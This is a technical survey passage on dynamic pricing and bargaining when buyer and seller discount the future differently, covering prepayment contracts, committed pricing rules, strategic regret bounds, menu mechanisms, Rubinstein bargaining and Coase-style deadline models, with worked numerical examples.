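In *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism*, Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2013) also have the buyer pay up front, even though everyone in their model has the same discount factor. The buyer's value changes over time. An advertiser, for instance, knows from the start how much profit she makes on each sale, but she only gradually learns how many of her advertisements lead to sales.

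Kakade and colleagues have the seller offer a single buyer a menu of contracts. Under each contract, the buyer pays a fee before the first round and can then buy at a fixed price in every round. Contracts with lower prices have higher fees. Suppose the buyer's value in each round is s, which she knows from the start, multiplied by a factor that varies independently of s. Under some conditions on the distribution of s, which the uniform distribution meets, they prove that no other way of selling earns more. This holds even if the seller knows that the value will rise or fall over time.

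If each good costs the seller c and s is uniform on [0,1], a buyer chooses a price of cs/(2s − 1). With c = 0.1, a buyer with s = 1 chooses a price of 0.1, while one with s = 0.6 pays a smaller fee and chooses a price of 0.3. When the goods cost the seller nothing, the price is 0 for everyone who signs, and the contract is essentially the prepayment offer, but Vanunts and Drutsa's seller cannot charge anything before the first round, so he has to include the fee in the price of the first good.

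When the buyer's value changes from day to day, a fee can earn more than a constant price even if both players are equally patient. Suppose each day's fish is worth 0.5s or 1.5s with equal probability, and the buyer learns which only that morning. With γ = 0.8, every buyer with s above 1/2 accepts a fee of 2.5 followed by free fish, which earns the seller 1.25. The best constant price earns 0.94, because some buyers refuse it on days when the value is low. The equal-weights theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the value never changes.

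A buyer who pays for future goods before knowing what they are worth may regret it. Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, find this unsettling and note that consumer law sometimes forbids it, citing 2011 European legislation that lets online shoppers return goods for free. They therefore require the buyer's surplus to be at least zero in every round. The prepayment offer violates this requirement on the first day, when the buyer pays 2.5 for a fish worth at most 1. A constant price of 1/2 satisfies it, so the guarantee costs the seller nothing when the players are equally patient and the buyer's value is fixed.

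When the value changes, a seller who gives this guarantee can still do better than charging the best price for each good separately. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example with two goods where the buyer learns the value of the second only after dealing with the first. The first is worth between 1 and 100, and any price p in that range sells with probability 1/p, so every price earns 1 on average. The second good's value follows the same kind of distribution with a much higher upper limit, so it averages 101, but the best price for that good also earns only 1.

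The seller asks the buyer to name a payment b for the first good and gives her a b/101 chance of getting the second one free. That chance is worth b to her on average, which makes up for the payment, so she has no reason to name less than the first good is worth to her. The seller earns 1 + ln 100 ≈ 5.6 on average, compared with 2 from separate prices, and the buyer doesn't lose in either round.

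## Committed prices when the buyer is the less patient side

Suppose the game lasts two days, and the discount factor is 0.8 for the seller and 0.2 for the buyer. With a prepayment offer, the seller would now charge 0.6 for the first fish and give the second for free. He would expect to earn only 0.3 from this offer, compared with 0.45 from charging 1/2 on both days. A buyer who takes both fish pays a discounted total of 0.6 either way, since 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. But the seller discounts the second day's payment by a factor of 0.8, so two payments of 1/2 are worth 0.9 to him.

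The seller would like to postpone payment even further. Prices of 0.4 today and 1 tomorrow would also cost the buyer 0.6 and would be worth 1.2 to the seller. But the buyer would take today's fish and refuse tomorrow's, because no fish is worth more than 1 to him. The seller can still profit from the buyer's impatience, but only by cutting the price after a refusal.

### Why a refusal should now lower the price

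If a seller who charges 1/2 on both days instead charges 0.49 on the second day when the buyer refuses on the first, some buyers with values just above 1/2 will wait. To have them buy on the first day, the seller must lower the first price by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, the value to the buyer today of saving 0.01 tomorrow. Half of all buyers then pay 0.002 less, which costs the seller 0.001 on average. But the 1% of buyers with values between 0.49 and 0.5 now buy a fish on the second day, which adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.49, or about 0.004.

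If the buyer's factor were also 0.8, the first price would have to fall by 0.008. The cut would then cost the seller 0.004 and bring in slightly less, as the theorem for equal weights implies. The seller gains from the cut only because the buyer discounts tomorrow more heavily than the seller does.

### The best rule for two days

Let z_1 be the lowest value that buys on day two after a refusal, and z_2 the lowest value that buys on day one. The price after a refusal is then z_1. After an acceptance, the seller knows that the value is at least z_2, and Vanunts and Drutsa prove that he should charge exactly z_2. A buyer with value z_2 must be indifferent on day one between buying and waiting, so the first price p_1 satisfies

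z_2 − p_1 = 0.2(z_2 − z_1), which gives p_1 = 0.8z_2 + 0.2z_1.

Buyers between the two cut-offs pay z_1 on day two, which the seller counts as 0.8z_1. Buyers above z_2 pay p_1 and then z_2. With uniform values, the seller's expected revenue is therefore

(z_2 − z_1) × 0.8z_1 + (1 − z_2)(p_1 + 0.8z_2) = 0.8z_1(1 − z_1) + (1 − z_2)(1.6z_2 − 0.6z_1).

At the maximum, both derivatives are zero:

0.2 − 1.6z_1 + 0.6z_2 = 0 and

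1.6 − 3.2z_2 + 0.6z_1 = 0.

In the solution, the seller asks 0.518 on day one, then z_1 ≈ 0.336 after a refusal or z_2 ≈ 0.563 after an acceptance. He expects 0.484, about 7.6% more than the 0.45 from a constant price.

The next table checks that buyers behave as planned. It gives each buyer's discounted surplus from his four possible plans.

| Buyer's value | Refuse both days | Refuse, then buy at 0.336 | Buy at 0.518, then refuse | Buy at 0.518, then at 0.563 |
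|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0** | −0.007 | −0.218 | −0.270 |
| 0.45 | 0 | **0.023** | −0.068 | −0.090 |
| 0.54 | 0 | **0.041** | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.282 | **0.330** |

The buyer with a value of 0.54 refuses a price below his value, as strategic buyers did in the first section. The price cut still benefits the seller because only the few buyers with values between 0.518 and 0.563 hold out for it, while it attracts everyone with a value between 0.336 and 0.5, who would never have bought at a constant price of 1/2.

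The same calculation works for other discount factors. Here the seller's factor stays at 0.8.

| Buyer's factor | First price | Price after a refusal | Price after an acceptance | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 0.518 | 0.336 | 0.563 | 0.484 |
| 0.4 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.556 | 0.467 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.442 | 0.537 | 0.455 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

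The two-day rule in the first section halved the price after a refusal, which was too deep a cut for most buyers. With a well-chosen cut, the seller gains from any buyer less patient than he is, though only 1% at a factor of 0.6.

### From prices to cut-off values

Vanunts and Drutsa's second theorem extends this method to any finite number of rounds, T. The buyer has 2^T possible plans, which can be sorted by the discounted quantity of fish each gives him, starting with refusing everything. Each pair of neighbouring plans has a cut-off, the value at which a buyer is indifferent between the two. There are 2^T − 1 cut-offs, as many as there are prices in a pricing rule. The prices and cut-offs determine each other through linear equations like the one for p_1 above.

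The theorem replaces the search over pricing rules with a search over cut-offs z_1 ≤ z_2 ≤ ... ≤ z_k, where k = 2^T − 1. The highest expected revenue of any rule equals the maximum of

Σ (1 − F(z_i)) M_ij z_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j from 1 to k. F(z_i) is the probability that the buyer's value is at most z_i, and the numbers M_ij depend only on the two discount sequences. This expression is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in the cut-offs and also linear in the fractions of buyers above them.

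For two days with factors of 0.8 and 0.2, it is

0.8z_1(1 − z_1) + (1 − z_2)(0.8z_2 − 0.6z_1) + 0.8z_3(1 − z_3).

Setting z_3 = z_2 gives the revenue formula we maximised above. The only term that mixes two cut-offs is −0.6z_1(1 − z_2), where 0.6 is the difference between the discount factors. With equal weights there are no mixed terms, so every cut-off is 1/2 and the best price is constant, as before.

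The theorem requires that the weights be positive in all T rounds, that the seller be more patient than the buyer round by round, and that the buyer's sequence be regular in Vanunts and Drutsa's sense, meaning that no two plans give him the same discounted quantity. Vanunts and Drutsa think the theorem would hold without regularity, which rules out only finitely many geometric sequences for any given T.

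The second condition comes from a step in the proof. The theorem considers only rules under which every plan is best for at least one value, so Vanunts and Drutsa have to show that the seller loses nothing by using such a rule. Under the offer of 0.6 for the first fish with the second one free, nobody would buy only the first. If the seller instead charges 0.5 for each fish, buying both costs the buyer the same as before, and a buyer with a value of exactly 1/2 is equally happy to buy only the first. The seller's revenue from each buyer of both fish rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

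The general proof makes a change like this for each unused plan in turn. Each change moves a payment to a later round and leaves the buyer's other plans equally good for him. The seller doesn't lose from the change if his discount ratios are at least as high as the buyer's in the rounds between. A reviewer of Vanunts and Drutsa's paper thought the method would fail on a longer prepayment offer, where a fish is already free and its price cannot fall further. The proof avoids this by starting with the plans that stop buying earliest, so the large first price comes down before the later ones matter.

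The theorem does not cover a seller who is more patient than the buyer overall but not in every round. Vanunts and Drutsa leave that case open, but suggest using something like a prepayment offer in any round where the buyer has the higher discount ratio.

### Three rounds: a price that rises after a refusal

In the two-day solution, the price falls after a refusal and rises after an acceptance. A pricing rule is consistent if it never sets a price below one the buyer has accepted or above one he has refused. Vanunts and Drutsa find that the best rule for three rounds can be inconsistent, even though the buyer's value never changes. When the seller's discount factor is 0.8 and the buyer's is above roughly 0.54, a buyer who refuses the first price and accepts the second faces a third price above the one he refused.

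For example, with a buyer's factor of 0.6, the best prices for uniform values are:

| Buyer's answers so far | Next price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.435 |
| Refused | 0.416 |
| Refused, refused | 0.391 |
| Refused, accepted | 0.452 |
| Accepted | 0.571, and again in round 3 |

A buyer with a value of 0.5 refuses 0.435, then pays 0.416 and 0.452, for a discounted surplus of 0.068. If he accepted the first price, he would gain 0.065 on the first day and nothing after, because later prices would be 0.571. His refusal shows only that he didn't want to face those higher prices. When he then accepts 0.416, the seller learns that his value is at least 0.452 and charges that amount.

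The rule earns 0.629, compared with 0.61 for a constant price. Vanunts and Drutsa found similar patterns when values were not uniform.

### Endless games

The theorem requires a last round, so for infinite games Vanunts and Drutsa fold all rounds from some round τ onwards into one, as described earlier, and solve the resulting τ-round game. Folding keeps the seller more patient than the buyer round by round, so the theorem still applies.

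With discount factors of 0.8 for the seller and 0.2 for the buyer, the seller gains a great deal from changing the price even once. He charges 0.553 on the first day, then 0.629 every day after that if the buyer accepted, or 0.326 if the buyer refused.

| Last round with a new price (τ) | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 (constant price) | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.69 |

A seller who knew each buyer's value would expect revenue of 2.5. The gain from τ = 2 is 23%, much more than the 7.6% in the two-day game, because the later rounds now account for 80% of the seller's total weight and only 20% of the buyer's. The seller earns most of its revenue after the buyer has made the only decision that affects it.

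### Selling a single fish to an impatient buyer

A patient seller can exploit a buyer's impatience even when he has only one item to sell. *Optimal Pricing Schemes for an Impatient Buyer* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who doesn't discount and who announces in advance how the price will change over time. The buyer chooses whether and when to buy, and a purchase ends the game.

Suppose there are two dates and the buyer puts a weight of 0.2 on the second. With uniform values, the seller's best prices are 0.625 now and 0.375 later. A buyer with a value above 0.6875 buys at once, and one with a value between 0.375 and 0.6875 waits. The seller's expected revenue is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 from a single price of 0.5. If both sides discounted equally, the seller should sell only at the first date, a result that Deng and colleagues credit to Nancy Stokey's 1979 work.

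With unlimited time, the seller could collect almost the buyer's full value. He would set a price just below the highest possible value, wait until the buyer's discount weight had become tiny, and then lower the price to just below the next possible value. Each buyer would rather pay nearly his full value now than wait that long. With less time, the best schedule groups neighbouring values and sets one price for each group. As the time limit shortens, groups merge until only one price remains.

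Deng and colleagues write the buyer's discount function as e^(−t), but this covers every continuously decreasing discount function, because we can relabel the dates to match. All that matters is how far the function falls before the deadline.

The seller can also offer lotteries, in which the buyer pays for a chance of getting the good. If he fixes all the lotteries in advance, he earns no more than from a schedule of prices. He can earn more when later lotteries may depend on which earlier ones the buyer chose, in extreme cases by a factor close to the number of possible buyer values. This advantage comes from separating buyers quickly, so it disappears when time is unlimited.

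### What the seller has to know

The seller needs to know the buyer's discount sequence and the distribution of values to choose good prices. As with the prepayment offer, he may not know how patient the buyer is. One reviewer of Vanunts and Drutsa's paper suggested assuming only that the seller knows how discount factors vary between buyers.

The table shows what the seller earns under the two-day rule if he sets prices for a buyer with a discount factor of 0.2 but the buyer's true factor is different.

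| Buyer's true factor | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.484 |
| 0.4 | 0.452 |
| 0.6 | 0.421 |
| 0.8 | 0.389 |

If the buyer's discount factor is above about 0.41, the seller would have done better with a constant price. Underestimating the buyer's patience is therefore the costly mistake here, unlike with a prepayment offer, because too many buyers then wait for the discount.

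The second requirement may be harder to meet. Vanunts and Drutsa point out that advertising platforms can estimate the distribution from plenty of past bids, but the meta-review of their paper notes that those bids came from strategic buyers. Under the two-day rule, for instance, 48% of buyers have values above the first price of 0.518, but only 44% accept it. If the buyers' discount factor were 0.6, only 35% would. A platform that took these responses at face value would underestimate what its space is worth to advertisers.

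Reviewers also worried about computing time, since each extra round doubles the number of cut-offs. After Vanunts and Drutsa replied, one reviewer accepted their explanation of how to handle an unknown discount factor but found their answer about computing time unsatisfying. They call the approximation efficient in their published abstract. That seems fair only if a few rounds are enough, which the numerical results suggest.

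Another reviewer asked how these rules compare with simpler ones that need no distribution. Researchers had already developed several of these simpler rules, using a different measure of success.

### Strategic regret

Without a distribution, the seller can't maximise his expected revenue, so he compares himself with a seller who knows the buyer's value. Amin and colleagues call the shortfall strategic regret. For a buyer whose value never changes, it is

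Σ (v − a_t p_t)

over the T rounds, where the buyer answers in whatever way is best for him. The seller counts every round equally, while the buyer discounts. Researchers judge a pricing rule by its regret at the worst value between 0 and 1. The seller learns successfully if his regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks to nothing.

The usual measure of regret in machine learning would not work here because it takes the buyer's actual answers as given when it compares the seller's revenue with that of the best fixed price. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could choose to accept only prices below 0.05. A seller who learned to charge just under 0.05 would have almost no regret by this measure, yet he would earn about 0.75 less than the buyer's value every round.

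If the buyer doesn't discount, he and the seller have the same weights, so the theorem for equal weights limits the seller's expected revenue to T/4 when values are uniform. A seller who knew the buyer's value would expect T/2. The average regret is therefore at least T/4, and at least one value must produce a regret that large, so learning fails against this buyer.

Amin and colleagues proved more generally that, for any positive discount sequence that never rises, every pricing rule has a regret of at least Γ_B/12 for some buyer value, where Γ_B is the buyer's total discount weight over the T rounds. The total weight matters because it measures how much a buyer can gain later by refusing to buy now.

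Amin and colleagues point out that the difficulty is in using the information. A seller who posted random prices would soon know the buyer's value quite precisely, but only as long as he didn't use the buyer's answers to set later prices.

### Searching for the buyer's value

Amin and colleagues' first rule starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays where it is. Because each cut is small, the buyer gains very little by refusing again.

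Suppose T is 10,000, each price cut is about 1%, and the buyer has a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.75. An honest buyer would accept the first price below 0.8. This buyer holds out for a slightly lower price, refusing 26 times before he accepts 0.772. The seller loses about 21 from the refusals and 279 from the low price in later rounds, so the total regret is 300 out of a possible 8,000. In general, the regret is at most of order Γ_B√T.

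Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that no rule of this kind can do much better. If the price only falls until the first acceptance and then stays fixed, the regret is at least of order √T, even when the buyer is honest. This is because small cuts take too many rounds to reach a low value, while large cuts can take the price well below what the buyer would have paid.

They therefore start from a faster search, which Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton designed for honest buyers in 2003. The seller raises the price in steps of 1/2 until the buyer refuses. He then searches between the last accepted price and the refused one in steps of 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256, squaring the step after each refusal. This finds an honest buyer's value with very few refusals, so the regret is of order log log T, which grows extremely slowly. (With logarithms to base 2, it is about 4.3 for a million rounds.)

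To discourage lies, Mohri and Muñoz Medina have the seller repeat each refused price for r rounds before moving on, so a buyer who pretends that his value is lower must give up several fish. With a discount factor of 0.75 and r = 10, only buyers whose value is within 0.21 of a price could gain by refusing it dishonestly. With r = 20, that distance falls to 0.011. For the buyer in the last example, 27 repetitions guarantee a regret of at most 128. In general, when γ is above 1/2, the regret is at most of order Γ_B log T log log T, provided the seller knows an upper bound on γ.

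This method also requires the seller to know T, because a longer game needs more repetitions. If he doesn't know T, no consistent rule can learn successfully, however many times he repeats each refused price. A buyer whose value is just above the current price gains almost nothing by accepting it, so he refuses it to get lower prices later. Under a consistent rule, the price can never return to the buyer's value, so the seller loses a small but fixed amount in every later round and his total regret is proportional to T.

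*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) describes a rule that solves this problem by sometimes returning to a refused price and going above it, though it still never goes below an accepted price. Its regret is of order log log T for a buyer with a fixed discount factor, and the seller doesn't need to know T. No posted-price rule can improve on that order, because Kleinberg and Leighton proved that even an honest buyer causes regret of order log log T.

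Returning to refused prices may confuse buyers, so Drutsa also constructs a rule that never lowers its price. Its regret is of the same order, under mild conditions on the buyer's weights. He extends the first rule's guarantee beyond geometric discounting, to falling weights whose discount ratio never rises. Many rules that don't use T, including all consistent ones, also fail for every positive discount sequence with a finite sum.

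### Offering a menu

When the buyer refuses a price, the seller loses the whole value of a fish. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) avoids most of that loss by letting the buyer choose between two amounts at different prices. An amount such as 0.6 can mean part of a fish, a 60% chance of getting one or a lower level of service.

Suppose the seller knows that a buyer's value for a whole fish is between 0.4 and 0.8. He offers a choice of 0.6 of a fish for 0.24 or a whole fish for 0.48. A buyer with a value of 0.5 gains 0.06 from the smaller portion and 0.02 from the whole fish, while one with a value of 0.7 gains 0.18 and 0.22. A buyer's choice therefore reveals whether his value is above or below 0.6, and the seller earns something in either case.

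In general, if the value lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit l + δ, the menu is

1 − δ of a fish for (1 − δ)l, or

a whole fish for l + δ²/2.

The whole fish is better for the buyer by δ(v − m), where m is the midpoint of the range. The range starts at 0 to 1, so the menu is initially just a posted price of 1/2. As the range narrows, the two portions become more alike, and the seller's loss per round shrinks in proportion to δ.

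To keep the buyer honest, the seller repeats the same menu for a whole phase and stops trading for good if the buyer switches between options. A buyer who lies must then take the worse option many times. After each phase, the seller narrows the range of values the buyer might have to 5/8 of its width. In the example, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.65 if the buyer took the smaller portion, or 0.55 to 0.8 if the buyer took the whole fish. Both ranges include values near 0.6, so it doesn't matter which option a buyer with such a value picks.

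Later phases last longer, but the loss per round falls faster than their length grows. Zuo proves that under geometric discounting, the total regret is of order Γ_B. If the buyer's discount factor is fixed, the regret has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

| Pricing rule | Order of the regret | With a fixed buyer's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Small cuts (Amin and colleagues) | Γ_B√T | √T |
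| Search with repeated prices (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | Γ_B log T log log T | log T log log T |
| Returning to refused prices (Drutsa) | Γ_B log Γ_B log log T | log log T |
| Two-item menus (Zuo) | Γ_B | Constant |

The seller still needs to know the buyer's discount factor to decide how long each phase should last.

### Asking the buyer to name his value

Economists often study a different kind of rule, called a direct mechanism. The buyer names a value at the start, and the seller follows the schedule of amounts and payments he announced for that value. The buyer may leave on any day. The schedule must make it best for the buyer to name his true value and stay to the end.

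Zuo proves that menu rules and direct mechanisms have the same lowest possible regret for any positive discount sequence that never rises. For every menu rule, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcome and revenue at every value, and for every direct mechanism that satisfies the conditions above, there is a menu rule that earns at least as much at every value. Posted prices are equivalent in the same way to direct mechanisms that deliver either a whole fish or nothing each day. These results assume that payments are never negative and that an indifferent buyer does what is best for the seller.

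Converting a direct mechanism into a menu is harder than the reverse, because a menu can't charge two buyers different prices for the same portion. Suppose the direct mechanism charges one buyer 0.3 and another 0.4 for the first fish. The seller instead charges both 0.3 and adds the difference to the second buyer's next payment, adjusted for discounting. If that buyer values money the next day at half as much, the extra payment is 0.2. He is no worse off, and the seller, who doesn't discount, gains 0.1. Vanunts and Drutsa's proof postponed payments for the same reason. If the two buyers choose the same portion again the next day, the seller postpones the difference again. No difference can remain in the last round, because the buyer paying more would have reported the other buyer's value instead.

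Zuo uses this equivalence to show that, for any positive sequence that never rises, the seller can't bring the regret below order Γ_B even with menus. Suppose the buyer's value is either 1/2 or 1, and let A be the discounted quantity that the seller delivers to a buyer who names 1/2. A buyer with a value of 1/2 pays at most 1/2 per fish, so the seller's regret from the fish he withholds is at least (Γ_B − A)/2. A buyer with a value of 1 could also name 1/2 and gain at least A/2, so the seller has to leave him at least that much surplus. Delivering more fish to the first buyer reduces the first loss but increases the second, and the larger is always at least Γ_B/4.

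## Bargaining when the seller cannot commit to future prices

Every pricing rule in the last two sections assumes that the seller keeps his promises about future prices. But a seller who promised never to cut his price will want to cut it once the buyer has refused, and a buyer who expects this has a good reason to refuse. Without commitment, each player has to predict what the other will want to do later, so both players' discount sequences matter. In the simplest case, the players divide a single surplus and neither has private information.

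### Taking turns to divide a pie

Player 1 makes the first proposal in Rubinstein's alternating-offers game over a pie of size 1. Each round of delay multiplies his payoff by δ_1 and player 2's by δ_2.

Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when he proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when she proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and proposing one round later:

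1 − x = δ_2 y and 1 − y = δ_1 x.

Substituting for y gives

x = (1 − δ_2)/(1 − δ_1δ_2).

With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, player 1 keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. If player 2 moved first, player 1 would still get about 0.643, so most of player 1's advantage comes from patience.

Rubinstein proved that no other split is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rasmusen (2001) points readers to an easier proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most that player 1 could get in any equilibrium when he proposes. He would accept δ_1M from player 2, so she can get at least 1 − δ_1M when she proposes. She therefore refuses any offer below δ_2(1 − δ_1M) when he proposes. Hence M is at most 1 − δ_2(1 − δ_1M), so M is at most x. The same argument shows that the least he could get is at least x.

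If the number of rounds is fixed, the players can work backwards from the last offer.

| Rounds | Player 1's share when player 2 makes the last offer | Rounds | Player 1's share when he makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 5 | 0.862 |
| 10 | 0.576 | 11 | 0.770 |
| 20 | 0.688 | 21 | 0.725 |
| 40 | 0.713 | 41 | 0.715 |

Making the last offer is a big advantage in a short game. Every two extra rounds multiply the gap between the equilibrium share and its limit of 0.714 by δ_1δ_2 = 0.72, so in a 40-round game it hardly matters who makes the last offer.

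The same reasoning covers other discount sequences. If the players share a list of weights that never rise and shrink to zero, player 1 keeps

1 − γ_2 + γ_3 − γ_4 + ....

Player 1 gets the parts of the pie that would disappear if player 2 refused his offers, and player 2 gets the parts that would disappear if he refused hers. With weights 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, he gets (1 − 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5. A four-round horizon gives him nothing, because the whole pie disappears if he refuses her last offer. Geometric weights with γ = 0.75 have the same total weight as the four-round horizon, 4, but give him 0.571.

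Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for each round of delay. Player 1 gets the whole pie if he loses less per round than player 2, however small the difference.

### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

Players may settle early because they dislike waiting or because they fear the talks will collapse. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare alternating-offers games with each of these motives. They relate both kinds of game to John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximises the product of the players' gains. A player's gain is the utility of his share minus his utility at the disagreement point.

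As the loss from one more round becomes negligible, the equilibrium split in each game approaches a Nash solution, but the two games use different utilities and disagreement points. If the players are impatient, the utilities describe how they trade money against time, and the disagreement point is what they get if they bargain forever. If the talks may break down, the utilities describe the players' attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what each has after a breakdown.

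Suppose that delay reduces the value of money by the same percentage for both players, and that neither gets anything without a deal. Player 2 is risk-neutral, but player 1 is risk-averse, with utility √x from a share x when outcomes are uncertain. If only impatience pushes them to agree, nothing is uncertain, so attitudes to risk don't matter. The agreed split maximizes the product of their payoffs, x(1 − x), and each player gets half. If they instead face a risk of breakdown, the product is √x(1 − x), and player 1 gets only a third. He gives up a sixth of the pie because he is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

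The disagreement point can matter just as much. Suppose both players are risk-neutral, but player 1 could collect 0.4 elsewhere after a breakdown. The product is then (x − 0.4)(1 − x), and maximizing it gives him 0.7. Under impatience alone he still gets 0.5, because a threat to leave for 0.4 would not be credible.

If the buyer and seller are both risk-neutral and a breakdown leaves them with nothing, a shared risk of breakdown leads to the same split as an equal degree of impatience. In this case, survival probabilities and discount weights are interchangeable.

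### One sale, a private value and a deadline

Here the seller makes all the offers for a single durable good, such as a house, and only the buyer knows its value. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can change his price quickly enough loses nearly all his market power, because buyers wait for the price cuts they expect.

Dilmé (2023), in *The Role of Discounting in Bargaining with Private Information*, lets the seller change the price at any moment up to a deadline T. The seller discounts at rate r_s and the buyer at rate r_b. Let v_t be the highest value that has not yet bought, and p*(v) the best single price when the seller knows only that the value is below v. If the good costs the seller nothing, two equations determine the equilibrium:

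p_t = e^(−r_s(T−t)) p*(v_t), and

dp_t/dt = −r_b(v_t − p_t).

The second equation keeps the next buyer indifferent. Waiting a moment longer saves him money, but also delays his surplus of v_t − p_t.

The first comes from the seller's choice of how fast to cut the price. If waiting were strictly better, sales would stop for a while, but then he could gain by selling slightly earlier to the remaining buyer with the highest value. If rushing were strictly better, he would cut the price to zero at once, and no buyer who expected this would pay anything. He must therefore be indifferent between all speeds, including selling nothing until the deadline. His expected revenue then equals what he would get by waiting until the deadline and charging the best single price. For uniform values, this revenue is e^(−r_sT)/4.

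More time therefore hurts the seller, and for any positive r_s his revenue approaches zero as the deadline moves further away. But even a fully patient seller, with r_s = 0, earns only 1/4. For example, if r_b = 1 and T = 3, his price starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.18 by time 1 and 0.02 just before the deadline. He charges different buyers different prices but gains nothing from it. If he could commit to lowering the price steadily from 0.714 to 0.286, he would earn 0.357. Without commitment, buyers would not believe this schedule, because he would be tempted to cut the price faster.

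Patience can also hurt the buyer. Suppose that r_s = 1, T = 1 and a buyer has a value of 0.2. If buyers discount at rate 0.5, he buys at time 0.64 for 0.070, and his discounted surplus is 0.094. If they discount at rate 2, he buys at time 0.18 for 0.044, and his discounted surplus is 0.109. Impatient buyers wait only if the price is falling fast, so a refusal from one of them is stronger evidence of a low value, and the seller has to cut the price sooner. The sale then happens further from the deadline, where the seller's position is weaker, and this lowers the price further. The effect depends on the seller knowing that his buyers are impatient.

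A less patient seller usually charges less, because the deadline is worth less to him. He may charge more if the buyers who value the good most are also the most expensive to serve. A customer who badly needs a machine repaired, for instance, may know that the damage is extensive. If serving a buyer with value v costs c(v), the first equation becomes

p_t = c(v_t) + e^(−r_s(T−t)) (p*(v_t) − c(v_t)).

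In Dilmé's example, values are uniform and a buyer with value v costs c(v) = 3v²/4 to serve. The best single price is 0.667, but the highest-value buyer costs 0.75 to serve, so the seller opens below cost and makes up the loss on later sales. With T = 3, he opens at 0.688 if his discount rate r_s is 0.1 and at 0.746 if it is 1. The more impatient seller cares less about later profits, so he accepts a smaller initial loss. His later prices are lower than the patient seller's.

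Dilmé extends the model to discount rates that change over time, which affect both when the buyer and seller agree and what the buyer pays. When the good costs nothing to provide, sales speed up whenever either player's rate is high, but the price falls faster only when the buyer's rate is high.

### When patience pays

*Bargaining with Binary Private Information* (Dilmé, 2024) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the seller collects nearly the whole surplus as he becomes more patient. In its model, the good has only two possible values, both above the seller's cost. There is no deadline, and the seller can change the price only once per round.

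Suppose the buyer values the good at 1 or 0.5 with equal probability and has a discount factor of 0.8. The seller's last price is 0.5, which everyone accepts. One round before the last, a buyer with a value of 1 will pay up to 0.6, since 1 − 0.6 = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5). Two rounds before the last he will pay up to 0.68, and three rounds before, up to 0.744. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of remaining rounds grows. A longer series of price cuts lets the seller start higher, but the seller then waits longer for the remaining sales.

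| Seller's discount factor | First price | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 0.98 | 0.795 | 0.6 |
| 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.708 |

The whole surplus is 0.75 on average.

This depends on rounds of a fixed length. Suppose we keep the two players' discount rates from the row for 0.98 but shorten the rounds. The seller still goes through only about eight prices before reaching 0.5. If he can change the price every second, a buyer with a value of 1 has to wait only about eight seconds for the lowest price, so the buyer refuses any price much higher than that. This is Coase's conjecture, and Dilmé proves it for any pair of discount rates.

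A deadline restores some of the seller's power. Suppose the high value has probability 0.8 and the seller can change prices continuously. If the deadline is close enough, he asks for 1 throughout. Some high-value buyers accept immediately, others buy at a steady rate, and a final group buys at the deadline. As his discount rate falls to zero, his revenue approaches 0.8, what he would earn from a single take-it-or-leave-it price of 1. A very patient seller therefore gets nearly the full surplus of 0.9 if each refusal causes the buyer a real delay, but only the single-price revenue if he can cut the price again at any moment before a deadline.

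### Hiding a value until near the end

The fishmonger has a further problem because a buyer who accepts a high price will be back tomorrow. Hart and Tirole's 1988 paper includes a finite game of this kind, in which the buyer knows which of two values a good has for him and the uninformed seller makes every offer. Klaus Schmidt's 1993 paper allows any finite number of types and swaps the roles, so an uninformed buyer makes offers to a seller who knows his own cost.

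According to Devanur and colleagues, the two papers prove that in every equilibrium of a long finite game, the price stays at the lowest possible value until a fixed number of rounds before the end, so adding rounds only lengthens the low-price phase. In Schmidt's version, the buyer offers a price equal to the highest possible cost until near the end.

To see why, suppose a fish is worth either 0.4 or 1 to the buyer, and γ = 0.75. If he accepts any price above 0.4, the fishmonger knows that his value is 1 and charges 1 from then on. Accepting therefore brings him less than 0.6 in total. If he refuses and the price returns to 0.4, the next two fish alone bring him

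0.6 × (0.75 + 0.5625) = 0.79.

The buyer refuses, so the fishmonger learns nothing and only loses a sale by asking for more than 0.4. Near the end, few cheap fish remain, so the buyer has too little to gain from keeping his secret. The same may be true if γ is below 1/2, because all later rounds together then count for less than today's. Schmidt therefore requires the informed player's discount factor to be above 1/2, but does not restrict the uninformed player's.

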